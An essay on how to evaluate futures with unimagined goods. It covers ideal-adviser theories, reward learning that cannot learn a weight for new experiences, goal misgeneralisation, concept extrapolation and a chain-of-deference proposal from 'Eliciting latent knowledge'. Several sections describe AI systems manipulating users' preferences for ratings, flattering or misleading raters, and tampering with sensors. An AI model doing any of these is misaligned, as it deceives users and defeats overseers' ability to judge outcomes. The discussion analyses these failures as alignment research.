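Sobel considered a way to avoid this. The adviser could live one life, forget it, live the next with a fresh mind, and recover all her memories at the end. He objected that suddenly remembering a life is unlike living it, so she might still misjudge how much each life had been worth to her. The procedure might also drive her mad. People change over the years, so an adviser built from someone at 20 may disagree with one built from the same person at 60. And an adviser who had experienced near-perfect lives might think the actual person better off dead, much as someone might be horrified at the prospect of living with a severe brain injury.

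Branwen replies that Sobel's argument requires a judge who never makes mistakes. People get by with rough comparisons in ordinary life, and Branwen cites a thesis by Stephen Campbell that proposes comparing lives in pairs, accepting that the ranking will be imprecise. This is a good reply when the lives have much in common. But in the table the two orders lead to opposite verdicts, and tolerating small errors doesn't help us decide which to accept.

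In another thesis, Anton Tupa argues that the adviser need not take up the viewpoint of each life. She could know all the facts about a life, including how the people living it feel, and judge it from her own viewpoint, keeping her own concerns. But then, much like the would-be vampire whose friends all tell her they are glad they changed, she would know that people love the new good without being able to see what they love about it.

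Muehlhauser and Williamson prefer a kind of parliament. A computer would simulate many versions of a person, developed from different starting ages along different paths, and some of them would vote and trade with one another. No version would have to live every life or lose her memory. But no member could compare her own life with all the others from experience, and the result depends on which versions are chosen. The altered life will probably win if 60 of the 100 members come from paths through it, but probably lose if only 40 do. Muehlhauser and Williamson warn that if most paths lead to insanity, choosing members at random would produce a mostly insane parliament.

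Their article does not fully answer the worry that the adviser might wish the actual person dead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who commented on it, suspected that the worry arises because people typically feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains. An adviser used to a life worth 100 would see a life worth 10 as a disaster, although someone who rises from 5 to 10 has gained. Yudkowsky would correct this distortion before asking for advice. The correction would not help if the adviser had higher standards. An adviser who remembered a friendship of a thousand years might think little of one that lasted fifty, even if she felt no loss.

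### When the adviser cares about other things

Rosati also argued that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about. Norlin describes a woman who freely tells her friends about their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them, but if the woman lacks that empathy, she may be unmoved by what the adviser wants for her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself would like her to.

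Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's motives include her ideals about what kind of person to be. If the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, a kinder adviser's advice reflects something she already cares about. Norlin suggests giving the adviser all the information the person herself can take in, but no more, which would keep the adviser closer to her. Both suggestions make sense for tact but help less with unconceived goods, because people have no ideals about an art that nobody has imagined, and they may need the information they cannot take in.

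Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, points out that even a sympathetic adviser needs some rule for turning her own wants into advice. Suppose the adviser has learned to love expensive wine. She might not recommend it to the actual person, because he wouldn't enjoy it enough to justify the price. But then she is relying on a view about what benefits him, which is what her advice was supposed to define. Requiring her to be benevolent has the same problem, since being benevolent means wanting what is good for others.

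Shemmer proposes that the adviser may recommend only what she could in principle justify to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. He imagines an informed self who converts to a religion that the evidence permits but does not require. The convert wants the actual self to convert too but can offer no reason that the actual self ought to accept, so Shemmer's condition would exclude this advice. It would also exclude advice to take a drug if the only argument for it is that everyone who takes it approves. But if people can appreciate a new art only by experiencing it, the condition may also exclude advice to pursue it. Shemmer concludes that even this version of the theory conflicts with ordinary ideas about well-being.

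### Values people may already have

In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), the philosopher David Lewis defined something as a value for a person if she would want to want it when she was perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. A person can therefore have a value she has never had occasion to discover, just as a lump of sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water.

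Bostrom (2003), in *Human Genetic Enhancements*, applied Lewis's theory to posthumans, beings with vastly greater capacities than people have now. He compares present people to chimpanzees, who lack the brainpower to understand what being human is like. Some posthuman ways of feeling and thinking may be extremely valuable, although no human can form a realistic idea of them. On Lewis's theory, they may already be values for us because of our present dispositions. If so, someone who favours exploring posthuman life isn't giving up human values for alien ones. An evaluator could then favour a transformed future on present people's behalf, even if those people would reject it when asked.

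Bostrom claims only that this may be so, and his argument can't support a stronger claim. Lewis's definition doesn't indicate which unknown ways of living would pass the test, and people may be disposed to loathe some of them. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, objects that something unknown cannot be a reason. That is too strong, because a person can have a reason to open a sealed box if most boxes like it have held something good. But that reason comes from the earlier boxes, and the first radically altered life would have no close precedents.

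The philosopher Nicholas Agar compares Bostrom to someone who buys a house without seeing it. According to Vaccari, Agar illustrates the theory with a music lover who doesn't yet understand Bach's Mass in B Minor. The Mass may be among his musical values if he would enjoy it once he knew it. But Agar sees no reason to count the scent of dog excrement among our present values just because posthumans with a much keener sense of smell might regard it as a fine pleasure. He adds that the theory can also remove values, since an altered judge may reject things that people now hold dear.

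In the musical case, the listener learns to hear more while keeping his ears and his love of music, but a human could enjoy the excrement only after somebody rebuilt her nose and reversed her disgust. Lewis's definition permits different answers here because it depends on which conditions are ideal and who "we" are, both of which Lewis lists among the questions it raises. A defender of Bostrom could say that a human who fully understood the posthuman pleasure might still not want to want it, so it would not be one of her values. This reply answers the excrement example, but it also makes it less likely that posthuman values in general are already ours.

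Agar would judge radical enhancement by human values instead. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that the worth of an experience can depend on one's species. Posthumans may be right to prize experiences that have no value for humans, and humans who became posthuman might lose things they had been right to prize. An evaluator who takes this view at least knows what standard she is applying. She could still welcome a cure for an infection, and perhaps a lifetime of recorded music, because people enjoy it through an ordinary human capacity.

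But by the same standard, our distant ancestors would have had no reason to want to become human. Agar could accept this, since they had no human pleasures to miss. Bostrom would reply that they would have missed out on something valuable without knowing it. Agar and Bostrom disagree about whether a life can be better for a creature when nothing in how it now values things gives it a reason to want that life, and more facts about the life would not settle this.

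### Asking the same of all humanity

In 2004, Yudkowsky extended the idea from one person to everyone. His "coherent extrapolated volition" is, in part, "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. An AI would work this out and use the result to decide what a more powerful AI should aim for. Muehlhauser and Williamson stress that the proposal is a method for learning what people value. They argue that it therefore only has to be accurate enough, whereas a definition of value would have to give the right answer in every case.

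In a simple case, a woman reaches for a glass of bleach because she thinks it is water. An AI that only predicted her choices would expect her to drink it. Yudkowsky wants the AI to separate what she values from what she believes, replace her false belief with a true one, and run its model of her decision again. The model then predicts that she would choose water. Lonnie-Plus would give the same advice, but here it comes from a computer. Correcting beliefs isn't enough when she has never conceived of the good, because the model also needs new concepts and perhaps new tastes, which it could acquire in many ways.

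Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* examines the view that something is valuable to a person because she would favour it after an idealising process, such as a thousand years of reflection. Two copies of the same person might begin that reflection in different places, one among mathematicians and the other in a monastery, and end with different values although neither had made a mistake. Supporters of the view who hope that everyone's idealised attitudes would converge are making a further assumption. The adviser who lived two lives could live them in either order. Ten lives could be lived in 3,628,800 orders, and it is hard to see what would make one of them correct.

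Yudkowsky anticipated some of this. His definition covers only wishes on which the extrapolation converges, so the AI should not impose the values of one branch on everyone. Most branches would probably agree that people should not die of abscesses. But they may well disagree about new ends, and then the AI could say little about the goods the evaluator most needs advice on. Like a rule that all groups must agree, this condition would produce few bad approvals but leave many futures unranked.

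The definition also lets people's wishes determine how the extrapolation should proceed. This respects present people, but they would be choosing without the concepts the process is meant to give them. Someone who has never thought of a good can't say what kind of education would prepare her to judge it fairly.

### Teaching Rothschild to judge web search

Web search was an unconceived good in 1836, and its users today know what Rothschild would have had to learn.

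| What Rothschild receives | What he can then judge | What has changed in him |
|---|---|---|
| A description: a courier who fetches any printed page in a second | Its use for news and prices | Almost nothing |
| An account of computers, networks and indexes | What else it might be used for | His picture of the world |
| A month of using it | Whether it suits his own purposes | Some habits |
| A youth among people who look things up all day | What it is worth to someone whose curiosity grew up with it | His education, his friendships and many of his ambitions |

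After a month of using web search, he would still be a banker who loved his family and wanted early news. If he approved of it, the approval would be his own, and an evaluator could fairly cite it. But he would probably undervalue web search, because he would use it mainly to get news faster than a courier could bring it.

To appreciate it as a lifelong user does, Rothschild would need to have grown up with it. If memories of that youth replaced his own, the judge would be a modern person with Rothschild's name. If he kept both sets of memories, he would have to compare them, and his answer might depend on which set he had acquired last.

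Bostrom thinks people can gain large new capacities and remain themselves, as they do after an education or an unexpected cure. He expects that such additions would not easily end someone's existence if she kept most of her important memories, activities and feelings. By that standard, a Rothschild with two youths might still be Rothschild. But that isn't enough to justify deferring to him, because a man can remain the same person and stop caring about everything that made his opinion relevant. L. A. Paul's would-be vampire faces the same risk. The evaluator needs to know whether the informed Rothschild still has the original's concerns and whether his verdict depends on them.

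Rothschild could read and ask questions, so he had every faculty that web search requires. But the unconceived goods of a transformed future may require a sense that humans lack, or a memory many times larger than theirs. A present person would then need the new faculty before she could learn anything from even a month's trial. If she kept her old concerns and found that the good served them, her approval would be evidence of what present people want. If she approved only because the new faculty had given her new concerns, the evaluator would have learned what one possible successor thinks, and would need some other reason to favor that opinion over the views of unchanged people.

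## What an AI trained on present preferences can say about new goods

An evaluator could replace an imaginary adviser with an AI system that has learned people's values from their choices. The system could score a life with a sense that no human has, but whether that score means anything depends on which differences between options appeared in the choices it learned from.

### A weight that no choice can reveal

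Suppose a learner describes each possible life by its health, its free time and the amount of some new experience in it. The learner scores a life as

score = *a* × health + *b* × free time + *c* × new experience

To estimate the weights, the learner needs an assumption about how scores lead to choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common one, Boltzmann rationality. People usually pick the option with the higher score, and they do so more reliably when the gap between the scores is larger. In a simple version with two options, the chance of picking the first is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)), where *d* is the first score minus the second.

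The learner starts with a guess for each weight. After every choice, it changes each weight by

step size × (actual choice − predicted chance) × difference in that feature

where the actual choice is 1 if the person picked the first option and 0 if she picked the second. Say all the weights start at zero, and a woman picks a life with two more units of health over one that is otherwise the same. The learner had given this a 50 percent chance. With a step size of 0.1, *a* rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 2, or 0.1. Neither life contains any of the new experience, so *c* changes by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0, which is nothing. A million more choices like this would leave *c* exactly where it started.

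The table shows two learners that started with different values of *c* and trained on the same choices. Both ended up with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1.

| Future | Health | Free time | New experience | Score if *c* = 1 | Score if *c* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 8 | 6 | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| Transformed | 9 | 1 | 5 | 24 | 14 |

The two learners predict every choice in the data equally well, yet they rank the futures in opposite order. The transformed future is better if *c* is above 0.6, and the data contain no evidence about whether it is. Economists who value a good by its characteristics have the same problem when a product has a characteristic that no earlier product had. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) proves a related result for a broad class of models: the data identify only the part of a concept that varied among the observed cases, and predicting beyond that requires an assumption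 that ties unseen cases to seen ones.

A learner may also be unable to weigh a familiar feature if it always appears with another. In 1836, hardly anyone could hear an orchestra without being in a room full of people. Suppose the learner finds that such an evening is worth 3. The sound could be worth 3 and the company 0, or the sound 0 and the company 3, or the sound 4 and the company −1 if listeners found the company tiresome. A recording supplies only the sound, so the learner could score it at 3, 0 or 4, depending on which weights it uses.

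Even the weights on health and free time depend on assuming that people mostly choose what they want. Tan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that someone who had the opposite wants, and reliably chose what she wanted least, would make the same choices as an ordinary person. A preference for simpler explanations does not rule her out. Nobody believes that people are like this, but the reasons come from outside the record of choices.

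### Zero, caution and asking

The designers could set *c* to zero, and the transformed future would then score 19 and lose to the familiar one. This assumes that people would gain nothing from the new experience, so it isn't neutral. It is the same mistake as leaving *N* out of the sum. Designers can make it without noticing, because a common training method penalises large weights and pulls any weight that the data don't support towards zero. In the orchestra example, a penalty on squared weights would split the 3 evenly, since 1.5² + 1.5² is 4.5 while 3² + 0² is 9. The recording would then score 1.5 because of the form of the penalty, not because of anyone's taste in music.

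More cautious designers might accept that *c* could be anything from −1 to 1 and judge each future by its worst case. The transformed future then scores 14. A future with *n* units of the new experience beats the familiar one only if its health and free time are worth more than 22 + *n*. If neither can exceed 10 units, together they are worth at most 30. So no future with 8 or more units of the new experience can pass, even if everyone in it has perfect health and all the free time they could want. If *c* could be as low as −2, the limit falls to 4 units. If the designers can't set a lower limit on *c*, any amount of the new experience rules a future out.

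An evaluator this cautious would probably have approved antibiotics, which brought a large gain in health and few new experiences. But it rejects anything new enough, whatever else it brings. It also assumes that a familiar future holds no unknowns, although leaded petrol harmed people for decades in a world that seemed familiar to them.

Asking people looks more promising, but it works only if the system notices that there is something to ask about and people are able to answer. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a system would notice, using CoinRun, a simple game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. This is called goal misgeneralisation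 because the agent still plays capably but pursues the wrong goal.

Trinh and colleagues let the agent ask for help from a second agent that had trained with the coin in different places. The first agent asked when it was unsure what to do next. This helped, but most of its requests came after it had reached the wall and missed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better, and about as well as asking when a program detected an unusual scene.

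To find out why, the researchers trained controllers to decide when the agent should ask. One that saw the screen asked 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Another, which saw only the agent's internal features, asked 6.1 percent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 percent with it absent. The agent seems to have had no internal representation of the coin, because it could do well in training without one, so it could not be unsure about what the coin was worth.

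Even when a system asks at the right moment, people may have no settled answer. Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI chief executive that makes semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue. The government bans them and the company closes, making its shares worthless. But the shareholders now own the only such bears, which bring them status and are excellent companions. Armstrong finds he can't judge this outcome without more thought and information. He suggests that a person's verdict may depend on which analogy comes to mind first. If an AI mentioned pets to one group and servants to another, it might get sincere but opposite answers.

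### When a concept comes apart

Armstrong, a co-founder of Aligned AI, sees these cases as examples of model splintering, which happens when the world changes so much that an old concept no longer fits it. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with death. A stopped heart used to go together with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain, so people could define death as a stopped heart. Heart transplants then separated these features. A police AI that kept the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons for causing the deaths of patients who might be walking about the next day. Concept extrapolation means extending a concept to the new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

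A concept can have one obvious successor or several. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong gives the example of energy, which physicists carried over from Newton's theory to Einstein's in a modified form. The everyday idea of temperature has at least two successors, a quantity in physics and the feeling of warmth. He doesn't believe there is a true human value function for an AI to find, so he looks for extensions that people could live with. One success he cites is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which the people who wrote the phrase did not intend.

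Armstrong proposes that an AI should keep several extrapolations when a concept splinters. Suppose engineers train it on pictures of smiling people with "happy" printed on the picture, and of unsmiling people with "sad" printed on the picture. The training label could refer to the face or to the printed word. When the AI sees a picture of a smiling person with "sad" printed on it, it should keep both readings as candidates instead of silently settling on one. Armstrong thinks getting a good candidate onto the list is harder than choosing from it. He regards asking a human to choose as a stopgap for systems much less capable than people.

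One alternative is to combine the candidate values cautiously. Suppose an AI has ten evenings to plan and doesn't know whether people went to concerts for the music or the company. If it adds the two values, it may as well spend all ten evenings on one of them. If it adds their logarithms, so that each extra evening of the same thing counts for less, the best plan is five evenings of each. People then get half of what they could have had, whichever of the two they cared about.

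The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that some candidates are exact opposites. One might be that a person always wants a larger bank balance, and another that she will want a smaller one after a certain date. Her past behaviour fits both, and after that date there is nothing to trade off between them. Armstrong accepted that mixing works badly for directly opposed values. But he would give little weight to a sudden reversal with no sign of it in her behaviour, much as people expect familiar physical laws to hold tomorrow.

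That reply is good for money, because people have a long record of wanting more of it. The learners with *c* = 1 and *c* = −1 are also opposites, but there is no record of anyone wanting or avoiding the new experience, so neither value counts as a reversal of the other. If the AI averages them, it gets zero again.

### Testing the idea on a coin

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried the proposal on *CoinRun*, the game in which the agent above failed. They trained an agent with the coin always on the right, then let it explore, without reward, 50 levels where the coin was elsewhere. Their program compared the new scenes with the old and produced two candidate goals, which turned out to be reaching the right-hand side and getting the coin. In one version, the agent pursued the average of the two. In another, a person chose one of the goals after looking at a single picture for each.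 The researchers then tested the agents on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, jumping at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Pursues both candidate goals | 65.42% |
| Pursues the goal a person chose | 71.70% |

An agent that only runs to the right gets the coin more than half the time by accident, so the standard agent had learned little about coins. Pursuing both candidate goals raised the success rate by about 6.3 percentage points without human help, and a single choice by a person added about 6.3 more. Even then, the agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Fortune (2023) reported that Armstrong saw good progress with half as many exploratory examples, and that the company hoped eventually to need none.

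Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) developed the method further for images and text in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. They train two or more classifiers on the same labelled examples and then show them unlabelled examples from the new setting. Training pushes the classifiers to disagree more confidently on the examples where they already disagree most. On a set of photographs in which a bird's type usually matches its background, standard training correctly classified 51.1 percent of the hardest group of pictures, compared with 67.7 percent for an earlier method called DivDis and 70.9 percent for the new method.

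The user has to guess how often the candidate classifiers will disagree in the new setting, and the method does badly if the guess is too high. Daniels and colleagues also warn that the classifiers may learn to disagree about something irrelevant. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found that methods of this kind are highly sensitive to the distribution of the data.

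Choosing among the candidates can take a lot of evidence too. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), which introduced DivDis, gives a formula for how many labelled examples from the new setting are needed. A user needs about 880 labels to be 95 percent sure of picking the better of two candidates whose error rates differ by 10 percentage points, and about 35 if the rates differ by 50 points. One answer was enough in CoinRun because the person already knew that the game was about coins.

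*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trains agents on the situations where they fall furthest short of the best possible result, without needing a list of candidate goals. This works only if the designers can train in situations where the right and wrong goals call for different behavior, and can supply a reliable reward there.

All these methods need data from the new conditions, whether unlabelled examples, labels or rewards. Sometimes an AI could find a substitute in the old conditions. For example, if a lodger in 1836 paid extra rent for a room where he could hear a neighbour's piano through the wall, that would be evidence that he valued music without company, which recordings later provided. The old conditions offer no similar evidence about an experience that needs a new sense.

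### Language models and unfamiliar cases

Unlike the CoinRun agents, which knew only the game, today's language models have read about far more things than anyone has chosen between. Engineers often use a language model as the base for a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. Such a reward model can connect an untried good with novels, essays and reports about similar things. Its equivalent of *c* will rarely be exactly zero, and may be a sensible guess for a good that closely resembles old ones. But for a good that no one has yet conceived of, the score still depends on whatever resemblance the model happened to learn.

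A reward model with a good average score on unfamiliar cases may still be unreliable on some of them. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) examined the common finding that models which do better on familiar data also do better on unfamiliar data. It found that this pattern often came from averaging very different cases together, and that it broke down within some groups of similar cases. The paper is not about reward models, but averages can hide the same problem in them. Suppose engineers test a reward model on 950 unfamiliar questions about better ways to meet old ends and 50 about new ends. If it agrees with informed people on 90 percent of the first group but only 50 percent of the second, no better than chance, its overall score is still 88 percent.

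Large language models (LLMs) might also help estimate how people who were never surveyed would have valued a good. In slides from May 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe "LLM Time Machines", which use LLMs to estimate what a good was worth in earlier years. They had run eight surveys between 2016 and 2024, with about 1,500 Americans a year, on how much money people would want in exchange for giving up Facebook. They then gave the same choices to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, and asked it to answer as invented people whose age, sex and other characteristics matched the respondents. The median values from humans and the model did not differ significantly. The team then estimated values for years without a survey. They care more about changes over time than about the level in any one year.

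The match is encouraging for filling gaps in a survey, but finding no significant difference is weak evidence of agreement when the human figures are imprecise. The 95 percent interval for the 2016 and 2017 surveys was more than $20 wide, so the comparison could have missed an error of several dollars a month. Those two years' results were also published in 2019, so they could have been in GPT-4 Turbo's training data. Agreement with the later surveys is better evidence if their results had not been published when the model was trained. All the comparisons concern a service that was already familiar to respondents and well covered in the model's training data.

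Asking the same model to answer as someone from 1836 would be much less informative. Its training data covers what antibiotics and web search did for people, and telling it to ignore this may not work. Rothschild had no opinion of web search, so an accurate imitation of him would have none either. A sum in the model's answer would suggest that the answer drew on modern knowledge or was made up.

Researchers could instead train a model only on text written before a certain date. Comparing its answers with surveys from that time would test only whether it could predict what people said about goods they already had. To test its predictions about later goods, an evaluator would have to describe goods that arrived after the cutoff, ask the model how much people would come to value them, and compare its answers with what happened. Success would suggest that old texts contain clues about what people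 will later enjoy.

The test would also need to include goods that failed and goods that did harm. Most new goods that people remember succeeded, so a model that praised everything new would do well if the list were drawn carelessly. Even passing a careful test would show only that a model could predict people's later approval, not whether that approval was deserved. Such a model might have perfectly predicted drivers' satisfaction with leaded petrol, despite the harm it did.

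### When the AI changes the people who score it

A learner that people use every day can also change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob rates being shown them at −100. Seeing them once turns him into a conspiracy theorist, after which he rates being shown them at +100. The table adds up his ratings, counting each choice to leave the original Bob alone as 0.

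| Times the system shows him conspiracies | Total by Bob's view at each moment | Total by Bob's original view | Total by Bob's final view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 | +200 |
| 3 | +100 | −300 | +300 |
| 10 | +800 | −1,000 | +1,000 |

A system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Shortening its planning would protect Bob, but it would not prevent clickbait, which pleases people immediately and loses their trust later. A system that maximises Bob's final view will convert him at once. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare answers after reading them, so a chatbot can gain by flattering or misleading the reader.

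If the system uses Bob's original view, it leaves him alone. But if he had been a conspiracy theorist when it learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories and would draw him back if he ever changed his mind. Following a person's original preferences can also lead him into a life he will hate. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep encouraging him while he was miserable.

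Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules of this kind and find that each one either allows unwanted influence or is too cautious. One rule gives a single set of preferences authority over the others, as coherent extrapolated volition does, but somebody has to choose the set. The strictest rule allows a plan only if every version of the person likes it at least as much as having the AI do nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies. This resembles the rule that a future counts as better only if all groups agree, with versions of Bob in place of the groups.

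They also point out that the same numbers can describe influence that seems welcome. The table would be identical if it described piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, instead of conspiracies. Most people would judge the two cases differently, so they must be relying on something besides the ratings, such as whether the person is learning something true or could easily stop. An AI system that introduces new goods will often change people's tastes too. It can't tell from the ratings alone whether it is teaching people to enjoy a good or just making them easier to please, and scoring the system by what future people say would leave the same doubt.

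### Following the norms of a role

Tan and colleagues think AI developers should stop treating preferences as the target. They object to what they call preferentist assumptions: that people act roughly as if maximising a utility function, that rational agents should maximise expected utility, and that an AI should maximise the satisfaction of its user's preferences or the combined preferences of many people. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and sometimes have no ranking between values. Giving each outcome a number hides this, as well as the fact that preferences change with time and context.

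"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that each AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should act as a good assistant would. Many systems would follow different standards, instead of one system trying to satisfy everyone's combined preferences.

This helps with Bob, because people could agree that a good assistant doesn't change a user's beliefs to get better ratings. That standard would forbid the conspiracies, and no one would have to decide which version of Bob has authority. It also helps someone who wants to try a new good. Without knowing *c*, a good assistant can explain the risks, help her arrange a trial and make sure she can stop. People can use such standards even when they know little about the results, because the standards concern the assistant's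 behaviour, and people know a good deal about good behaviour.

Outcome evaluation is harder to avoid in other roles. If a government asks an AI to compare two plans for the next century, the standards for a good adviser must include a rule for handling *c*. The people negotiating those standards have only present concepts, so they can't supply the missing information. They could tell the adviser to assume zero, to be cautious or to ask, but each instruction has the faults described above.

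The standards can splinter too. In Armstrong's view, people know the concept of a "well-intentioned assistant" from human examples and would have to extrapolate it to a far more capable machine. A human assistant should do what the client has agreed to. If an AI offers a client a new sense that will change most of what she cares about, it isn't clear whether her agreement beforehand is enough or whether the AI should also count what she thinks afterwards.

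People could still agree on a modest standard for advisers. An AI comparing the two futures in the first table would have to report that the transformed one is better only if *c* is above 0.6, and that its data contain no evidence about *c*. The government would then know what it was assuming, whichever plan it chose. A system that gave only the figures 24 and 22, or 14 and 22, would make an assumption about *c* for the government.

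## Leaving the judgement to later people, step by step

An AI adviser that honestly reports having no evidence about *c* leaves the government to guess what the new experience is worth. People who had lived with the experience could judge its worth, but nobody has lived with it yet, and those who eventually do may have tastes that no present voter shares. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, suggest passing the decision to such people gradually. Present people judge only the near future and choose whom to trust next. The people they choose do the same, until the decision reaches someone who understands the goods in question. The proposal appears in the appendices of their report for the Alignment Research Center, an AI research group, as an illustration rather than a finished design.

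### How the chain works

The report is mainly about a more basic problem. Suppose an AI guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible action, and people choose the action whose predicted video looks best. That action might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would look fine, although the AI's model of events would include the theft. Christiano and colleagues want to train such a system to answer honestly when people ask about facts like this.

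"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" covers only questions that people already understand and that have clear answers, such as whether a diamond is still in a room. "How good would this future be?" is not such a question, because answering it for the distant future might require concepts people don't have, for example to decide whether some alien form of life has moral value. So an AI that honestly answered only the first kind of question could tell us whether a person in 2030 had eaten, but not whether an art form no one has yet imagined was worth having.

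The chain is meant to lead from easy questions to hard ones. Suppose a woman's AI must decide whether to lock her front door tonight. She compares the person she would be tomorrow if the door were locked with the person she would be if it weren't. If one had missed a meal and the other hadn't, she would rather trust the one who ate. She makes this choice without trying to work out how locking the door would affect the next century. The person she picks then chooses among the people she could be the following day, and so on. After many steps, the AI takes the action the last person in the chain would like best.

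People will usually leave the judgement to a slightly later version of themselves, but they can also choose someone wiser, or even a machine. In Carlsmith's terms, this chain is meant to reach sublime deference through many small acts of concrete deference.

The later people do not exist yet, so the AI has to predict whom they would choose. Christiano and colleagues think it only has to know that these people will be unhappy if they end up dead or powerless, not predict their opinions in detail. In practice, its task is therefore to keep people safe, gather resources and influence on their behalf, and wait for them to decide how to use them.

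An AI evaluator can therefore seldom use the chain today to rank a familiar future against a transformed one. If it can't predict what the last person in the chain would think of the new experience, it knows no more about *c* than before. But it has a reason to avoid actions that would rule out either future before later people can choose between them.

The proposal assumes that an AI can easily keep people safe and fairly happy, even while it competes with other AI systems for influence. It also assumes that people will accept a world in which AI systems provide only the basics, by present moral standards, while everyone works out what else they want. People lose little by waiting for a new art. Waiting for a cure does great harm, but people can approve a cure without leaving the judgement to later people, because it serves an end they already have.

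Christiano and colleagues also think that if it ever becomes unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong. This is a sensible warning sign over a day or a year, but over several centuries it could count against almost any radically new way of living. It therefore suits a scheme in which each person judges only the next step.

### How far a chain can drift

Each handover can go wrong. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of a serious error, the chance of completing 100 handovers without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. For 365 handovers, it is below 3 percent.

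Shorter steps should be easier to judge, but covering the same period takes more of them. A century of daily handovers, about 36,500 steps, would require a daily risk of about one in 36,000 to do as well as 100 yearly handovers with a 1 percent risk each. A person can easily tell whether tomorrow's version of her has eaten, but a slow change in her values may be too small to notice on any one day.

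Christiano and colleagues accept that small errors could make the whole chain go badly wrong, but reply that ordinary life carries the same risk. People already make choices that shape who they will be tomorrow, and they rely on that later self to choose well in turn. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a bucket brigade, a line of people passing buckets from hand to hand. With an AI's help, people could still change as cautiously as they would have without it. The argument is only that the same doubt applies to human life without AI, not that the chain leads somewhere good.

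The reply works if the two risks are equal, but a powerful AI could make them unequal because it would act on a mistaken preference far more effectively than the person could alone. People today also drift in different directions, so one person can notice another's mistake. If a whole society relied on a single chain, everyone would be committed to the same error.

The 37 percent figure holds only if nobody ever corrects an error. Suppose instead that at each step a sound chain still has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, but one that has gone wrong has some chance of recovering.

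| Chance of recovery at each step | Chains on course after 100 steps | Chains on course after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 5% | 83% | 83% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% |

If bad values are never corrected, almost every long chain of successors eventually fails, but even a modest chance of correction keeps most chains on course. However, a person whose values have gone wrong will tend to trust successors who share those values, so the correction may have to come from someone outside the chain.

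The calculation also depends on our being able to recognise an error. Values change when someone hands the judgement to a successor who has learned to love old recordings, and they also change when the successor is a fanatic. A person in 1836 might have called both changes errors.

### Judges from outside the world they judge

An AI that is supposed to please later people might find it easier to manipulate them than to serve them. For example, it may be hard to make money in a competitive economy but easy to persuade people that they are delighted with the results. Christiano and colleagues therefore want the people who judge a possible world to be different from the people who live in it, so that the AI would gain nothing by making the inhabitants easier to please.

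This would have protected Bob, whose AI system turned him into a conspiracy theorist to get better ratings. A version of Bob who had never seen the conspiracy theories would judge the world where he had seen them, and reject it.

However, using outside judges makes new goods harder to approve. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have different preferences from anyone in the world they are judging. For example, judges from a world without recordings may undervalue a world full of them. Using outside judges therefore keeps the evaluator from rewarding manipulation, but brings back some of the bias towards the familiar.

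### When hindsight creeps in

In the chain, people are supposed to judge a predicted future before the AI acts. If they asked the inhabitants afterwards instead, the AI would do best by producing inhabitants who approved. But hindsight can still influence judgements people make in advance.

Evaluators might look at a predicted world with strange technologies, new customs and people who want things that nobody wants today. They can't tell whether the inhabitants are happy because their lives are good or because someone has manipulated them. If the evaluators give this world a high score because its inhabitants look happy, they are adopting the inhabitants' opinion, even though they made the judgement in advance.

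The evidence they look at can have the same effect. The AI might show them reports that future people would write about their own lives, instead of predicted video of those people eating, working and talking. The reports may make a strange world much easier to understand, but if the writers have been misled, an AI that honestly predicts their words will pass on their mistake.

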